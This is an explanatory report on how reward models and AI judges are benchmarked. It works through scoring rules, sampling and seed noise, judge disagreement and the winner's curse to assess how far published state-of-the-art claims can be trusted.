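# How reliable are state-of-the-art claims for reward models and AI judges

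## How reward models and AI judges are scored, and what a state-of-the-art claim says

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, ideally a higher number for a better answer. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, rely on reward models because training needs far more judgments than people could supply. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of answers that scored well more likely. A cheaper use is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N answers to one prompt and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

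An AI judge is a language model that grades an answer, or picks the better of two, by writing out a verdict. It may be an ordinary chatbot instructed to judge or a model trained for the job. Judges and reward models overlap, since a judge can also supply the reward in RLHF, and many papers rank both in the same table. Researchers also use judges to test new ways of training chatbots. Their evidence that a method works is often that an AI judge picks the new chatbot's answers more often than the old one's.

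Papers in this field commonly claim state-of-the-art results, meaning that a model or method beats all earlier ones on a stated test. The meaning of such a claim depends on what the test counts as success, which in turn stems from how reward models learn.

### Learning from preference pairs

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt with two answers, one labelled better ("chosen") and one worse ("rejected"). The labels come from people, from automatic checks or from other language models. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard recipe, which rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Let c be the reward model's score for the chosen answer and r its score for the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen answer wins is

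P = e^c / (e^c + e^r) = 1 / (1 + e^(r − c))

and the loss, the penalty that training tries to make small, is

loss = −ln P = ln(1 + e^(r − c)).

Suppose the model gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so P is about 0.82 and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, P would be about 0.18 and the loss about 1.70, more than eight times as large. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over many thousands of such pairs, and the pairs the model gets badly wrong have the most effect on those adjustments.

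The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning on its own. Two reward models can be compared by how often each gives the right answer the highest score, but not by their raw scores.

### From scores to accuracy

*RewardBench*, launched by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in March 2024, was the first public benchmark for reward models. The model under test scores both answers in a pair, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen (better) answer gets the higher score. The margin doesn't matter, so 2.00 against 1.99 counts the same as 5 against −5. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50 percent on average.

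The order in which an AI judge reads two answers can sway its verdict. JudgeBench therefore shows every pair in both orders, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's page on the benchmark. The resulting score depends on how verdicts that change with the order are counted. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports JudgeBench scores of 50 percent for both a baseline judge that always picks the first answer and one that picks at random. *JudgePanel* (2026) reports a stricter figure, "stable accuracy", which credits a judge only for pairs that it gets right in both orders. Under that rule, the always-first judge would score zero and the random judge 25 percent, so a claim that a judge is "better than chance" is hard to interpret without knowing the scoring rule.

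### The main tests

Five benchmarks appear often in claims about reward models and judges. In the table, the information on RewardBench 2 comes from Malik and colleagues, the sizes of RewardBench and PPE's human half come from *JudgePanel*, and the information on RM-Bench and JudgeBench comes from *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

| Benchmark | One test item | Size | Score for guessing | Headline number |
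|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (2024) | a chosen and a rejected answer | 2,985 pairs | 50% | plain mean of four category scores |
| RewardBench 2 (2025) | one correct answer among four | 1,865 prompts | 25% | plain mean of six domain scores |
| RM-Bench (2024) | a better and a worse answer, each in three styles | 1,327 prompts, 11,943 comparisons | 50% | mean over three difficulty levels and four domains |
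| PPE (2024), human half | two answers and a person's vote | 16,038 pairs | 50% | agreement with the votes |
| JudgeBench (2024) | a correct and an incorrect answer | 620 pairs | 50% per verdict | varies by paper |

RewardBench sorts its pairs into Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. By 2025 the best models scored above 95 on it, which leaves little room to tell them apart. Leading models score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2, a harder successor from the same institute. Its six domains vary widely in size: 495 prompts for Focus (whether the answer is on topic), 475 for Factuality, 450 for Safety, 183 for Math, 160 for Precise Instruction Following and 102 for Ties. Malik and colleagues also used different methods across domains to establish which answer is correct. A small program can check whether an answer follows a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter u. For Factuality,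 two language models had to agree that an answer was accurate or inaccurate, and people did spot checks.

The Ties domain is scored differently from the others because its questions have several good answers, as with "Name a color of the rainbow", so plain accuracy would make no sense. The score combines whether every correct answer outranks every incorrect one with whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A reward model that puts both "red" and "green" above "brown" but scores "red" far higher than "green" loses credit.

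The headline score is an unweighted mean of the six domain scores, so a prompt in a small domain counts for more than one in a large domain. Precise Instruction Following, Math and Ties hold fewer than a quarter of the prompts but make up half of the score. One more correct answer in Precise Instruction Following raises the headline score by about 0.10 points, compared with 0.03 for one in Focus. The top model in Malik and colleagues' table, a reward model from the developer Skywork AI, has a headline score of 84.1. It would score about 88.7 if every prompt counted equally, because it does best in the large domains. Neither average is wrong, and there is a decent case for not letting Focus and Safety dominate the score, but the two averages are not directly comparable.

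RM-Bench was built around a known weakness of reward models, a liking for long and nicely formatted answers.

Each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer, each written in a concise, a detailed and a Markdown-formatted version. Pairing every version of the better answer with every version of the worse one gives nine comparisons. The better answer has the richer style in Easy comparisons, the styles match in Normal ones, and the worse answer has the richer style in Hard ones. *Open Rubric System* (2026) lists Nemotron-340B-Reward, a very large reward model, at 81.0 on Easy, 71.4 on Normal and 56.1 on Hard, where random guessing would score about 50. Its overall score is 69.5.

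Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has two halves. One measures agreement with the votes of real users, whose tastes differ, so a perfect score is hardly possible. The other uses questions with checkable answers and, as *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes, supports best-of-N tests of whether a model can pick out an objectively correct response.

JudgeBench also tests judges on correctness rather than taste. Its 620 pairs of answers come from hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote the answers for 350 pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the other 270. Wang and colleagues report one overall score across all the pairs, while *Open Rubric System* reports the unweighted mean of four subject scores as its headline figure. "JudgeBench" figures from different papers may therefore measure different quantities.

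The other family of tests uses a judge to rank chatbots. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions. A judge, originally GPT-4, grades each answer from 1 to 10, and the score is the average grade. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. The judge compares the chatbot's answer to each with one by GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the chatbot's win rate, usually with a statistical correction for the judge's bias toward longer answers. Arena-Hard is similar, with 500 difficult user requests and a fixed baseline model. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a score of 50 percent means the chatbot matches the baseline, not that the judge is guessing. None of the three tests has an answer key, so any error by the judge directly affects the score.

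### Who leads in late 2026

*Open Rubric System*, from February 2026, appears to report the highest published scores on RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. Its system, OpenRS, is an AI judge that writes grading criteria for each pair of answers before comparing them. It scores 90.7 on RewardBench 2 with Qwen3-235B as the underlying language model, and 93.3 on JudgeBench with gpt-oss-120b. With gpt-oss-120b it scores only 85.7 on RewardBench 2, so no single version of OpenRS has the top score on both tests.

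Later papers have not reported higher scores. In *Skill-RM*, published in June, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report 86.0 and 89.7 for their own system. They acknowledge that OpenRS leads on JudgeBench and connect that lead with its "customized evaluation setup". The highest scores in Wang and colleagues' November 2026 comparison are 71.5 and 65.3, but it covers mostly small models. Both papers still include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, models from 2024, among their general-purpose judges, and neither includes the strongest general models of late 2026. "Leader" here means the best system that someone has tested and written up. Among trained reward models, which return only a number, the Skywork model has the highest score in Chen and colleagues' table, at 84.1.

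### Two claims by one developer

The two papers on reward models from Skywork AI, which belongs to the Chinese company Kunlun, are unusually well documented, so they are a good case for examining state-of-the-art claims in detail.

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report that their 27-billion-parameter model held first place on the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024. Its score was 93.8, the unweighted mean of 95.8 on Chat, 91.4 on Chat Hard, 92.0 on Safety and 96.1 on Reasoning. They trained it with the standard Bradley-Terry loss on about 80,000 public preference pairs, selected from a pool of some 378,000, and argue that a small, carefully chosen dataset can beat a much larger one. By September 2025 the model had fallen to sixth on the same leaderboard, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026).

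Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published the follow-up, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, in July 2025 and revised it for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. This time they assembled 40 million preference pairs, kept 26 million after curation by human annotators and language models, and trained eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They report that their 8-billion-parameter model beats every existing open-weight reward model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on all seven benchmarks they used. These are the five in the table, with PPE's halves counted separately, plus RMB, a test of helpfulness and harmlessness.

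The lead over the best earlier open reward model in each column of the paper's main table ranges from 1.3 points on RewardBench to 19.0 on the correctness half of PPE. This lead is only over open reward models. On JudgeBench, the 8B model scores 80.0, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scores 86.2 at its highest effort setting. The paper includes this comparison.

### Four claims in one sentence

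A sentence like "our model achieves state-of-the-art performance" can mean that the model got a certain score, that it is really better than the runner-up, that the proposed method is the reason, or that the gain makes trained models better. Readers tend to infer all four, but each claim needs different evidence, and a paper can be right about one and wrong about another.

Whether the model got the reported score is the easiest part of the claim to check. The check requires the same model, test version and scoring rule, and ideally someone other than the developer to run it. Malik and colleagues list the higher-scoring Skywork 8B model at 84.1 on RewardBench 2, as its developers do, and its sibling built on Qwen3-8B at 78.4, where the developers report 78.2. *CLM-as-a-Judge* reports 87.6 for the 84.1 model, and 76.4 instead of 80.0 on JudgeBench. These differences are probably less serious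 than they look, because the rerun used 70 percent of the items, and a different way of averaging could by itself explain a gap of that size on RewardBench 2. Still, a score like 84.1 isn't fully reproducible unless the scoring rule is reported with it.

Saying that a model is better than the runner-up implies that it would still score higher with other questions or after another training run. In October 2024, Skywork's model scored 93.8 and the next model in the paper's table scored 92.7, which the table marks as not officially verified. If all 2,985 pairs counted equally, the 1.1-point gap would be about 33 pairs. Whether that is enough to separate two models depends on the noise in the scores, which can be judged from error bars, repeated runs or, best of all, each model's result on each item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page offers item-level results for 188 systems. Skywork-Reward-V2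 averages 85.8 over the seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model. A twelve-point gap is hard to explain by luck, but overlap between training data and test questions could still inflate it.

A comparison shows a method's effect only if nothing else changes. Skill-RM, by Chen and colleagues, gives a judge a set of instructions, checklists and tools to consult as needed, and averages 86.2 over three benchmarks. Its 20-point lead over GPT-4o, which averages 65.9 in the same table, doesn't measure the method's effect because the underlying language models differ. The same language model that Skill-RM uses, Qwen3.5-27B, averages 83.9 without the added set, so the method adds about 2.3 points here. When Chen and colleagues pasted the resources straight into the prompt instead, the average fell to 81.0, which suggests that organizing the material helps and that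 more material alone does not.

Benchmark accuracy cannot establish the claim that most people care about, that a better reward model yields better chatbots. Malik and colleagues found that the best reward model for RLHF depends on the training setup, and that performance can drop significantly when the reward model and the model in training come from different families. They warn that picking the top model on the leaderboard does not ensure a good result. The direct test is to train a model with the reward model and evaluate the result. Chen and colleagues did this with Skill-RM and got an average of 45.9 on three instruction-following tests, against 44.7 for the closest rival method, with a tie on one of the three, and they call the margins modest.

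Such a test requires a training run for every reward model in the comparison, whereas Wang and colleagues ran their smaller model on four benchmarks in under 23 minutes on two GPUs. This difference probably explains why the abstract reports the benchmark number.

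## How small a difference the benchmarks can detect

Any benchmark score would change slightly with different questions, another training run or, if an AI judge does the scoring, a different judge. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest gap between two systems that a benchmark can distinguish from this variation at a stated confidence level, usually 95 percent. Leaderboards report scores to a tenth of a point, which tempts readers to take seriously gaps much smaller than the benchmarks can detect.

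### Which questions are on the test

The 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2 stand in for all the similar prompts that its makers could have collected instead. Suppose a model gets a share p of n prompts right. Its standard error is the typical distance between that share and the share it would get on an endless supply of such prompts:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

The headline score averages six domains equally, so its standard error combines six of these terms:

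SE = (1/6) · √( sum over the six domains of p(1 − p) / n ).

The table below works this out for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a reward model that scores 76.5 in Malik and colleagues' results. The Ties row is an approximation because it treats the Ties score as plain accuracy.

| Domain | Prompts | Score | Standard error (points) | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 74.1 | 2.0 | 9% |
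| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 41.9 | 3.9 | 34% |
| Math | 183 | 69.9 | 3.4 | 26% |
| Safety | 450 | 96.4 | 0.9 | 2% |
| Focus | 495 | 90.3 | 1.3 | 4% |
| Ties | 102 | 86.2 | 3.4 | 26% |
| Headline score | 1,865 | 76.5 | 1.1 | |

A standard error of 1.1 points gives a 95 percent interval of about 74.3 to 78.7. The headline score weights all domains equally, so the three small domains produce 85 percent of the variance (the square of the standard error). Weighting every prompt equally instead would reduce the standard error to about 0.8 points.

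If two models each have a standard error of 1.1 points and their errors are unrelated, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.1 × √2, or about 1.6. Multiplying this by 1.96, the usual factor for 95 percent confidence, gives a minimum detectable difference of about 3.1 points. The models in positions 8 to 15 of Malik and colleagues' table include Claude Opus 4, a 70-billion-parameter model from Ai2 and two of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter models. Their scores span 1.4 points, from 76.7 to 75.3, so by this calculation their order is close to arbitrary. The top two models, at 84.1 and 82.1, differ by 2.0 points, which is also less than the 3.0 points needed to detect a difference between them.

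If one model really were 3.1 points better than another, sampling noise would still push the observed gap below the 3.1-point threshold about half the time. A real gap has to be about 4.4 points to have an 80 percent chance of being detected.

Adding prompts reduces this noise slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. Separating models 1.4 points apart would take about 9,000 prompts, five times as many as now. It would be more efficient to add prompts to the three small domains. Quadrupling only those would add 1,335 prompts and lower the standard error to about 0.7.

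The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent. RM-Bench draws its 11,943 comparisons from only 1,327 prompts, and a model that doesn't know the relevant fact is likely to fail several comparisons on the same prompt. For a score of 70, the standard error is 0.4 points if all the comparisons are independent and 1.3 points if each prompt counts as one observation. The true figure is somewhere between the two, so using 11,943 as the sample size overstates the precision.

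### Two models on the same questions

The 3.1-point threshold is too pessimistic in one respect. It treats the two models as if each had sat a different test, when in fact both answered the same prompts. A prompt that both get right, or both get wrong, contributes nothing to the gap between them. As Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, points out, scores on the same examples call for a paired test, such as McNemar's. This test uses only the items on which exactly one model is right. Let b be the number that only model A gets right and c the number that only model B gets right. The difference is significant at the 95 percent level if

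(b − c)² / (b + c) > 3.84.

Whether Skywork's 1.1-point lead on the original RewardBench in October 2024 was statistically significant depends on how many errors its model shared with its closest rival. If all pairs counted equally, Skywork's model made about 185 errors and the rival 218. An unpaired test would need a gap of about 1.3 points, so by that test the lead is not significant. If the models shared 100 errors, Skywork's model alone was right on 118 pairs and the rival alone on 85. McNemar's statistic is then 33² / 203, or 5.4, which is significant. If the errors overlapped only by chance, on about 14 pairs, the statistic would be 2.9, which is not. The lead becomes significant at around 60 shared errors. That much overlap is plausible because reward models often learn from overlapping data, but it can't be determined from the two headline scores.

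RewardBench 2 needs a slightly different calculation, because its domains carry different weights per prompt. The calculation takes the difference between the two models' results on each prompt (1, 0 or −1), finds the standard error of those differences within each domain, and combines the six standard errors as before. Miller recommended this kind of paired analysis in a 2024 paper on error bars for language-model tests. Pairing multiplies the minimum detectable difference by roughly √(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two models' results on individual prompts. If r is 0.5, the minimum falls from 3.1 points to 2.2. The top two models would be distinguishable if r were above about 0.55, but the eighth and fifteenth only if it were above about 0.8. Someone could check these correlations using the item-level results that Stanford AIMS Lab offers, without running any models.

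*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two sources of noise that the standard error can combine. Prediction noise is the variation in a model's answers to the same question, and data noise comes from the choice of questions. Their variances add up to the total variance. A trained reward model gives the same answer the same or nearly the same score every time, so almost all of its noise is data noise. An AI judge that writes out a verdict may reach a different one on each run, and averaging several verdicts per question reduces this prediction noise. Pairing reduces data noise and, according to the paper, can make differences several times smaller detectable.

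A score on a fixed list of 1,865 prompts is a fact about those prompts, but a developer choosing a reward model cares about prompts that aren't on the list.

### Which training run was used

Training a reward model again with the same method but a different seed, the random starting point, produces a different model. This matters when a paper claims that its method is better, but not when it makes a claim only about its published model, whose parameters are fixed. Adding test questions measures one trained model more exactly but gives no information about a model trained from another seed.

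The cure is more training runs, and a standard formula gives the number needed for each method:

n = 2 (z_a + z_b)² s² / d².

Here d is the gain to be detected, and s is the standard deviation of scores across runs that differ only in the seed. The constants z_a and z_b set the comparison's error rates. The usual choices are z_a = 1.96, which allows a 5 percent chance of declaring a difference where none exists, and z_b = 0.84, which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain of size d.

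Verma applied the formula to reinforcement learning runs of language models, where scores varied by about 5 points from seed to seed. Detecting a 5-point gain then takes 16 runs of each method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99. Hardly anyone trains a large model the roughly 198 times needed to compare two methods at that last level. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed because the formula squares the gain.

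The spread is also squared in the calculation, so the figure of 99 doesn't apply to every kind of model, but it isn't a freak result. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, and the range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured. They write that this check overturned five conclusions they had already written down. They acknowledge that three runs are very few for estimating a spread, and their 95 percent interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

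Other work finds much less variation. *SD-Search* (2026) retrained a search-assisted language model with five seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.8 points in the average score. By the formula, detecting a 2-point gain then takes only three runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) takes 1.5 points as the median spread between repeated test runs of the same AI agent, without retraining, which raises the number to nine. No single number of runs suits every model, so researchers have to measure s for the kind of model they are testing.

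The most thorough measurement of how reward-model accuracy varies across random seeds is in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained T5 language models of 220 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch, using five seeds at each size. They then turned each model into a reward model five times, with a different seed each time, which gave 25 reward models for every combination of task and size. Accuracy on held-out data of the same kind as the training data varied little, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 points. At a standard deviation of 1.2 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes six runs per method, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 23. Both are practical for small models.

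Reward models with similar accuracy still behaved differently. Eisenstein and colleagues had their reward models choose the best of 16 sampled answers. On the summarization and dialogue tasks, two reward models whose underlying language models came from different seeds picked different answers more than half the time. The spread on familiar data therefore probably understates the spread on a benchmark that a reward model's developer has not trained for.

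RewardBench 2 is such a benchmark. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models and don't report the standard deviation between seeds, but their appendix allows a rough estimate. Two models built on Tulu 8B SFT are listed with the same data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, and they score 60.0 and 59.1. Another such pair, built on Llama 8B Instruct, scores 72.9 and 71.9. If only the seed differs within each pair, the standard deviation is about 0.7 points, well within the range from 2023. This estimate rests on only two pairs, and models with the same listing may still have been trained differently. A third Tulu model with the same listing scores 6.1, evidently because Malik and colleagues deliberately trained it on flipped preference labels, as they did with some of their models.

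If seed noise on RewardBench 2 is roughly 0.7 points, it is smaller than the question noise of 1.1 points but not negligible. The combined standard error of one model's score is then √(1.1² + 0.7²), or 1.3 points, and an unpaired comparison of two methods with one run each could detect only a gap of about 3.7 points or more. Pairing the questions still helps, but it reduces only the question noise.

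Some papers measure how much reward scores vary between similarly trained models. This variation matters for training, where the size of the reward counts, but it doesn't translate into points of benchmark accuracy. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions and compared their scores for the same RewardBench answers. On a scale of 1 to 20, the standard deviation was typically about 2. Part of that is a constant offset between models, which doesn't change how each model ranks the answers. The variance of the gap between chosen and rejected answers was much smaller, averaging 2.37 on Chat and 0.09 on Reasoning. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found variances of 3 to 14 across ten models, even though the underlying Gemma model stayed frozen and only the small output layers were trained.

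A paper that repeats its runs may still not repeat the training that its main claim depends on. *Joint Reward Modeling* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) claims state-of-the-art results for a reward model that judges image edits. It averages benchmark scores over five inference seeds. It also repeats the training of an image editor with the reward model three times, and reports a gain of 0.95 ± 0.06 on one editing benchmark. This is good evidence that the editor's gain is stable with this particular reward model, but the paper reports no spread over training seeds for the reward model itself. The reward model's lead of 5.9 points over the next-best model on one benchmark would probably survive retraining. The weight chosen for written explanations in training beat the next lower weight by only 85.1 to 84.3, and that lead might not survive.

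Claims that a change makes no difference also need multiple runs. If a researcher removes a component and the score holds steady, the test may just be too noisy to detect the loss. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) gives the number of runs needed to show that two methods are equal within a chosen margin, and confirms that beyond a certain point enlarging the test set cannot substitute for more runs. Its case study estimates the variation between seeds from so few runs that the number needed for a margin of 0.01 could be anywhere from 4 to 3,542. The paper also advises using at least five runs per method where its formula suggests fewer, which seems sensible for the small numbers above too.

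In some cases, researchers can reduce the number of runs they need by reducing s. Verma found that one compressed, 4-bit version of a model had about a third of the standard version's seed-to-seed deviation, which cut the runs needed for one claim from 56 to about 7.

### Which judge did the scoring

The choice of judge also adds noise on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured this noise across 42 systems, made by running 14 language models with three prompt set-ups each. Nine AI judges each graded every answer three times, from 0 to 5, under the same instructions. Anand took 17 to 42 questions from each benchmark and added a fourth set of 30, chosen because systems had received widely different grades on them in a trial. The study produced about 350,000 judgments.

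The service that passed requests to the judges stored its replies, and at first it returned a copy of an earlier reply for 99.8 percent of the repeated grades. A researcher who missed this would have concluded that AI judges always give the same grade to the same answer.

Anand split the variation in the grades into components. When two systems face the same questions and the same judges, a hard question or a strict judge lowers both averages equally and cancels out, just as in a paired test. What remains is the error variance of a system's average grade:

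E = V_sq / Q + V_sj / J + V_sqj / (Q·J) + V_r / (Q·J·R),

where Q is the number of questions, J the number of judges and R the number of times each judge grades each answer. V_sq measures how much the systems' relative standing shifts from question to question, and V_sj how much it shifts from judge to judge. V_sqj covers the quirks of a particular judge on a particular question, and V_r the changes when a judge grades the same answer again. The minimum detectable difference is 1.96 · √(2E).

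Adding questions shrinks every term except V_sj / J. If one judge favors a system's style more than other judges do, that preference affects the system's grades on every question, so averaging over more questions estimates the preference more precisely but doesn't remove it.

On MT-Bench, with one judge and one run, the minimum detectable difference, which Anand calls the floor, is 0.63 points at 30 questions and 0.54 at the benchmark's usual 80. Anand's components imply that V_sj is about 0.029, so even with unlimited questions the floor would still be 1.96 · √(2 × 0.029), or about 0.47. Adding a second judge at 80 questions would lower it to about 0.40, more than any number of extra questions could. When Anand averaged groups of two or three judges, the remaining disagreement was 0.93 to 1.11 times what the formula predicts.

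Researchers are commonly advised to estimate uncertainty by resampling the questions. According to Anand, the resulting margins of error are too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8, because this method leaves out the disagreement between judges.

### How bad the judge problem is

Besides the floor, Anand reports a reliability coefficient, V_s / (V_s + E), where V_s is the variance between the systems' true averages. It runs from 0 to 1, and researchers conventionally want at least 0.8. With one judge, it cannot exceed V_s / (V_s + V_sj), however many questions the benchmark has. This ceiling depends heavily on which judges are included. Three of the nine served special purposes: a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge accessed through a different provider. The other six were current models.

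| Question set | Floor at 30 questions, nine-judge estimate (0–5 scale) | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8: nine-judge estimate / six-judge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.63 | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 / 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.58 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 / 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.71 | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 / 1 |
| Anand's selected questions | 1.24 | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 / 1 |

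None of the four sets reaches 0.8 under a single judge when the panel includes all nine judges. With only the six current judges, three sets do, and MT-Bench narrowly misses. Anand treats the six-judge figures as the main result and concedes that including a deliberately weak judge favors the paper's thesis. That concession weakens any claim that AI judging is hopeless, but the arithmetic still implies that every panel has a ceiling, which adding questions alone can't raise.

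The grading instructions matter as much as the panel. Anand used one generic set, whereas MT-Bench has its own, with a 1-to-10 scale and reference answers for the math, reasoning and coding questions. Switching to the MT-Bench instructions raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched material and cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. The floor at 30 questions changed much less, falling from 0.61 to 0.56 on the common scale.

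Human judges disagree too. On an older set of graded news summaries, disagreement between judges per unit of real difference between systems was 0.07 to 0.13 for AI judges, 0.34 for human experts and 0.67 for crowd workers, so replacing the AI judges with people would make the measurement less precise. But judges can agree and still be wrong. On the same summaries, going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, while the rank correlation with the experts' verdict rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

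Anand's biggest concession is about benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which ask the judge to choose between two answers instead of grading them. In a smaller experiment with this format, four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline on 24 questions, in both orders so that any preference for the first answer would average out. The ceiling rose to 0.986, and a single judge was enough to pass 0.8. Anand concludes that the low ceilings apply to grading against a generic rubric, not to AI judging in general.

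That conclusion is right about reliability, but the coefficient is high partly because the 12 systems differ so much, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini. A high coefficient therefore doesn't show that the benchmarks can distinguish a method from a slightly improved version of itself. The smallest difference they can detect doesn't depend on how varied the systems are, and it remains large. With one judge, it is 10.1 points of win rate for Arena-Hard's 500 questions and 9.8 points for AlpacaEval 2's 805.

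Here too, most of the remaining noise appears to come from the judge, although Anand attributes the size of these floors to the tests having only a few hundred questions. The paper's estimate of V_sj in the pairwise experiment is 0.0011, which gives a floor of 9.2 points even with unlimited questions. Adding a second judge helps much more than adding questions, and brings the floors down to 7.5 and 7.1 points. The V_sj estimate is shaky because it rests on 11 systems and four judges. It ranges from 0.00034 to 0.00207 across the five versions of the analysis, which would put the unlimited-question floor anywhere between 5 and 13 points.

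### Published gains against the floors

Anand compared these floors with the main improvements claimed in a sample of papers from 2024 to 2026. Sixty of the improvements were in average grades that could be converted to a 0-to-5 scale, and 53 were in win rates.

Seventeen of the sixty papers used MT-Bench, which makes them the fairest comparison. All 17 report gains below 0.54, the smallest difference the benchmark can detect with 80 questions. Their median gain is 0.17, or about 0.3 points on MT-Bench's 1-to-10 scale, where the smallest detectable difference is nearly a full point. Nine of the papers state how many questions they used, and their gains are also too small to detect with those numbers of questions.

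One weakness of this comparison is that the nine-judge panel and the generic instructions both raise the floor. With the six current judges, the floor would be about 0.39 if the other components stayed the same, and some of the 17 might then clear it. One can also argue that V_sj doesn't belong in the sum, because a paper that claims only that GPT-4 prefers the new chatbot doesn't need other judges to agree. Without V_sj, the noise from questions and repeated grading gives a floor of about 0.25 at 80 questions. The median gain of 0.17 is below that, so at least nine of the 17 would still fail.

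The wider comparisons are less exact. The 53 win-rate gains have a median of 7.0 points, and 37 of them fall below the pairwise floor with one judge and 27 with two. Of the 60 grade-based gains, 60 to 73 percent fall below the floor, depending on whether the floor is AlpacaEval 2's or Arena-Hard's. Most of those 60 gains came from tests that Anand never measured, and the pairwise floors come from Anand's own questions, judges and baseline, so Anand calls the 60-to-73 percent range an upper bound. The figure of 37 calls for similar caution because V_sj is so uncertain in the pairwise experiment.

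A gain below the floor may still be real. Anand reran 12 of the systems under identical settings, so that the true difference was zero, and the usual test wrongly reported a difference in only 2.5 percent of cases. When someone applies these tests, they rarely report false differences, but they miss small improvements, so they can't settle whether the typical MT-Bench gain is real. Seventeen results that all show gains would together be fairly strong evidence of improvement if they covered every method people had tried.

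## Choosing the best of many scores and leaving out the rest

The 17 MT-Bench gains almost certainly don't cover every method that people tried, because researchers seldom write up failed attempts. Even when every score is public, a model that comes first among close rivals usually owes its rank to some luck as well as quality, so its score tends to be a little too high. If developers also choose which scores to publish, readers can't tell how much luck contributed to the result.

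### The winner's curse

Suppose ten equally good reward models take the same test. Only noise separates their scores, so the one in first place is simply the one with the largest error in its favor. Statisticians call this the winner's curse: the top score among many noisy ones tends to overstate the winner's true quality. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the top score exceeds the truth by an average of

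E_N × SE,

where SE is the standard error of one score and E_N is the average maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table applies this to RewardBench 2, where the standard error is about 1.1 points.

| Equally good models | E_N | Excess, independent errors (points) | Excess, errors correlated at 0.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
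| 10 | 1.54 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

The last column is more realistic because the models all answer the same questions. Their shared error cancels out, as in a paired test, so the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the models' errors.

Models with a common ancestor tend to fail on the same questions, which raises r. Liu and colleagues count 16 of the top 20 models on the original RewardBench that use the same base model, directly or indirectly, or were trained on very similar data. They take this as a sign that open reward models have stagnated since September 2024. It also means that the top 20 models represent fewer than 20 independent trials. If the 16 counted as one trial, there would be five in all, and E_N would be 1.16 instead of 1.87. The true figure is somewhere in between, because the 16 models are not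 identical. The overlap reduces the winner's curse, but it also makes the 20 high scores weaker evidence that the field's methods work, because most of them could share a single flaw in the data.

The winner's curse is also weaker when models really differ in quality. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) simulated two models on 500 tasks, with true success rates of 50.0 and 50.5 percent. The winner's score was 1.2 points too high on average, and the worse model won 43.4 percent of the time. When they widened the true gap to 10 points, the better model almost always won, and the inflation almost disappeared.

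### Comparing every model with every other

A ranking of 100 models contains 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. If all 100 were equally good, testing every pair at the usual 5 percent false-positive rate would still declare about 248 pairs different, so anyone who searches a big results table for significant wins will find some.

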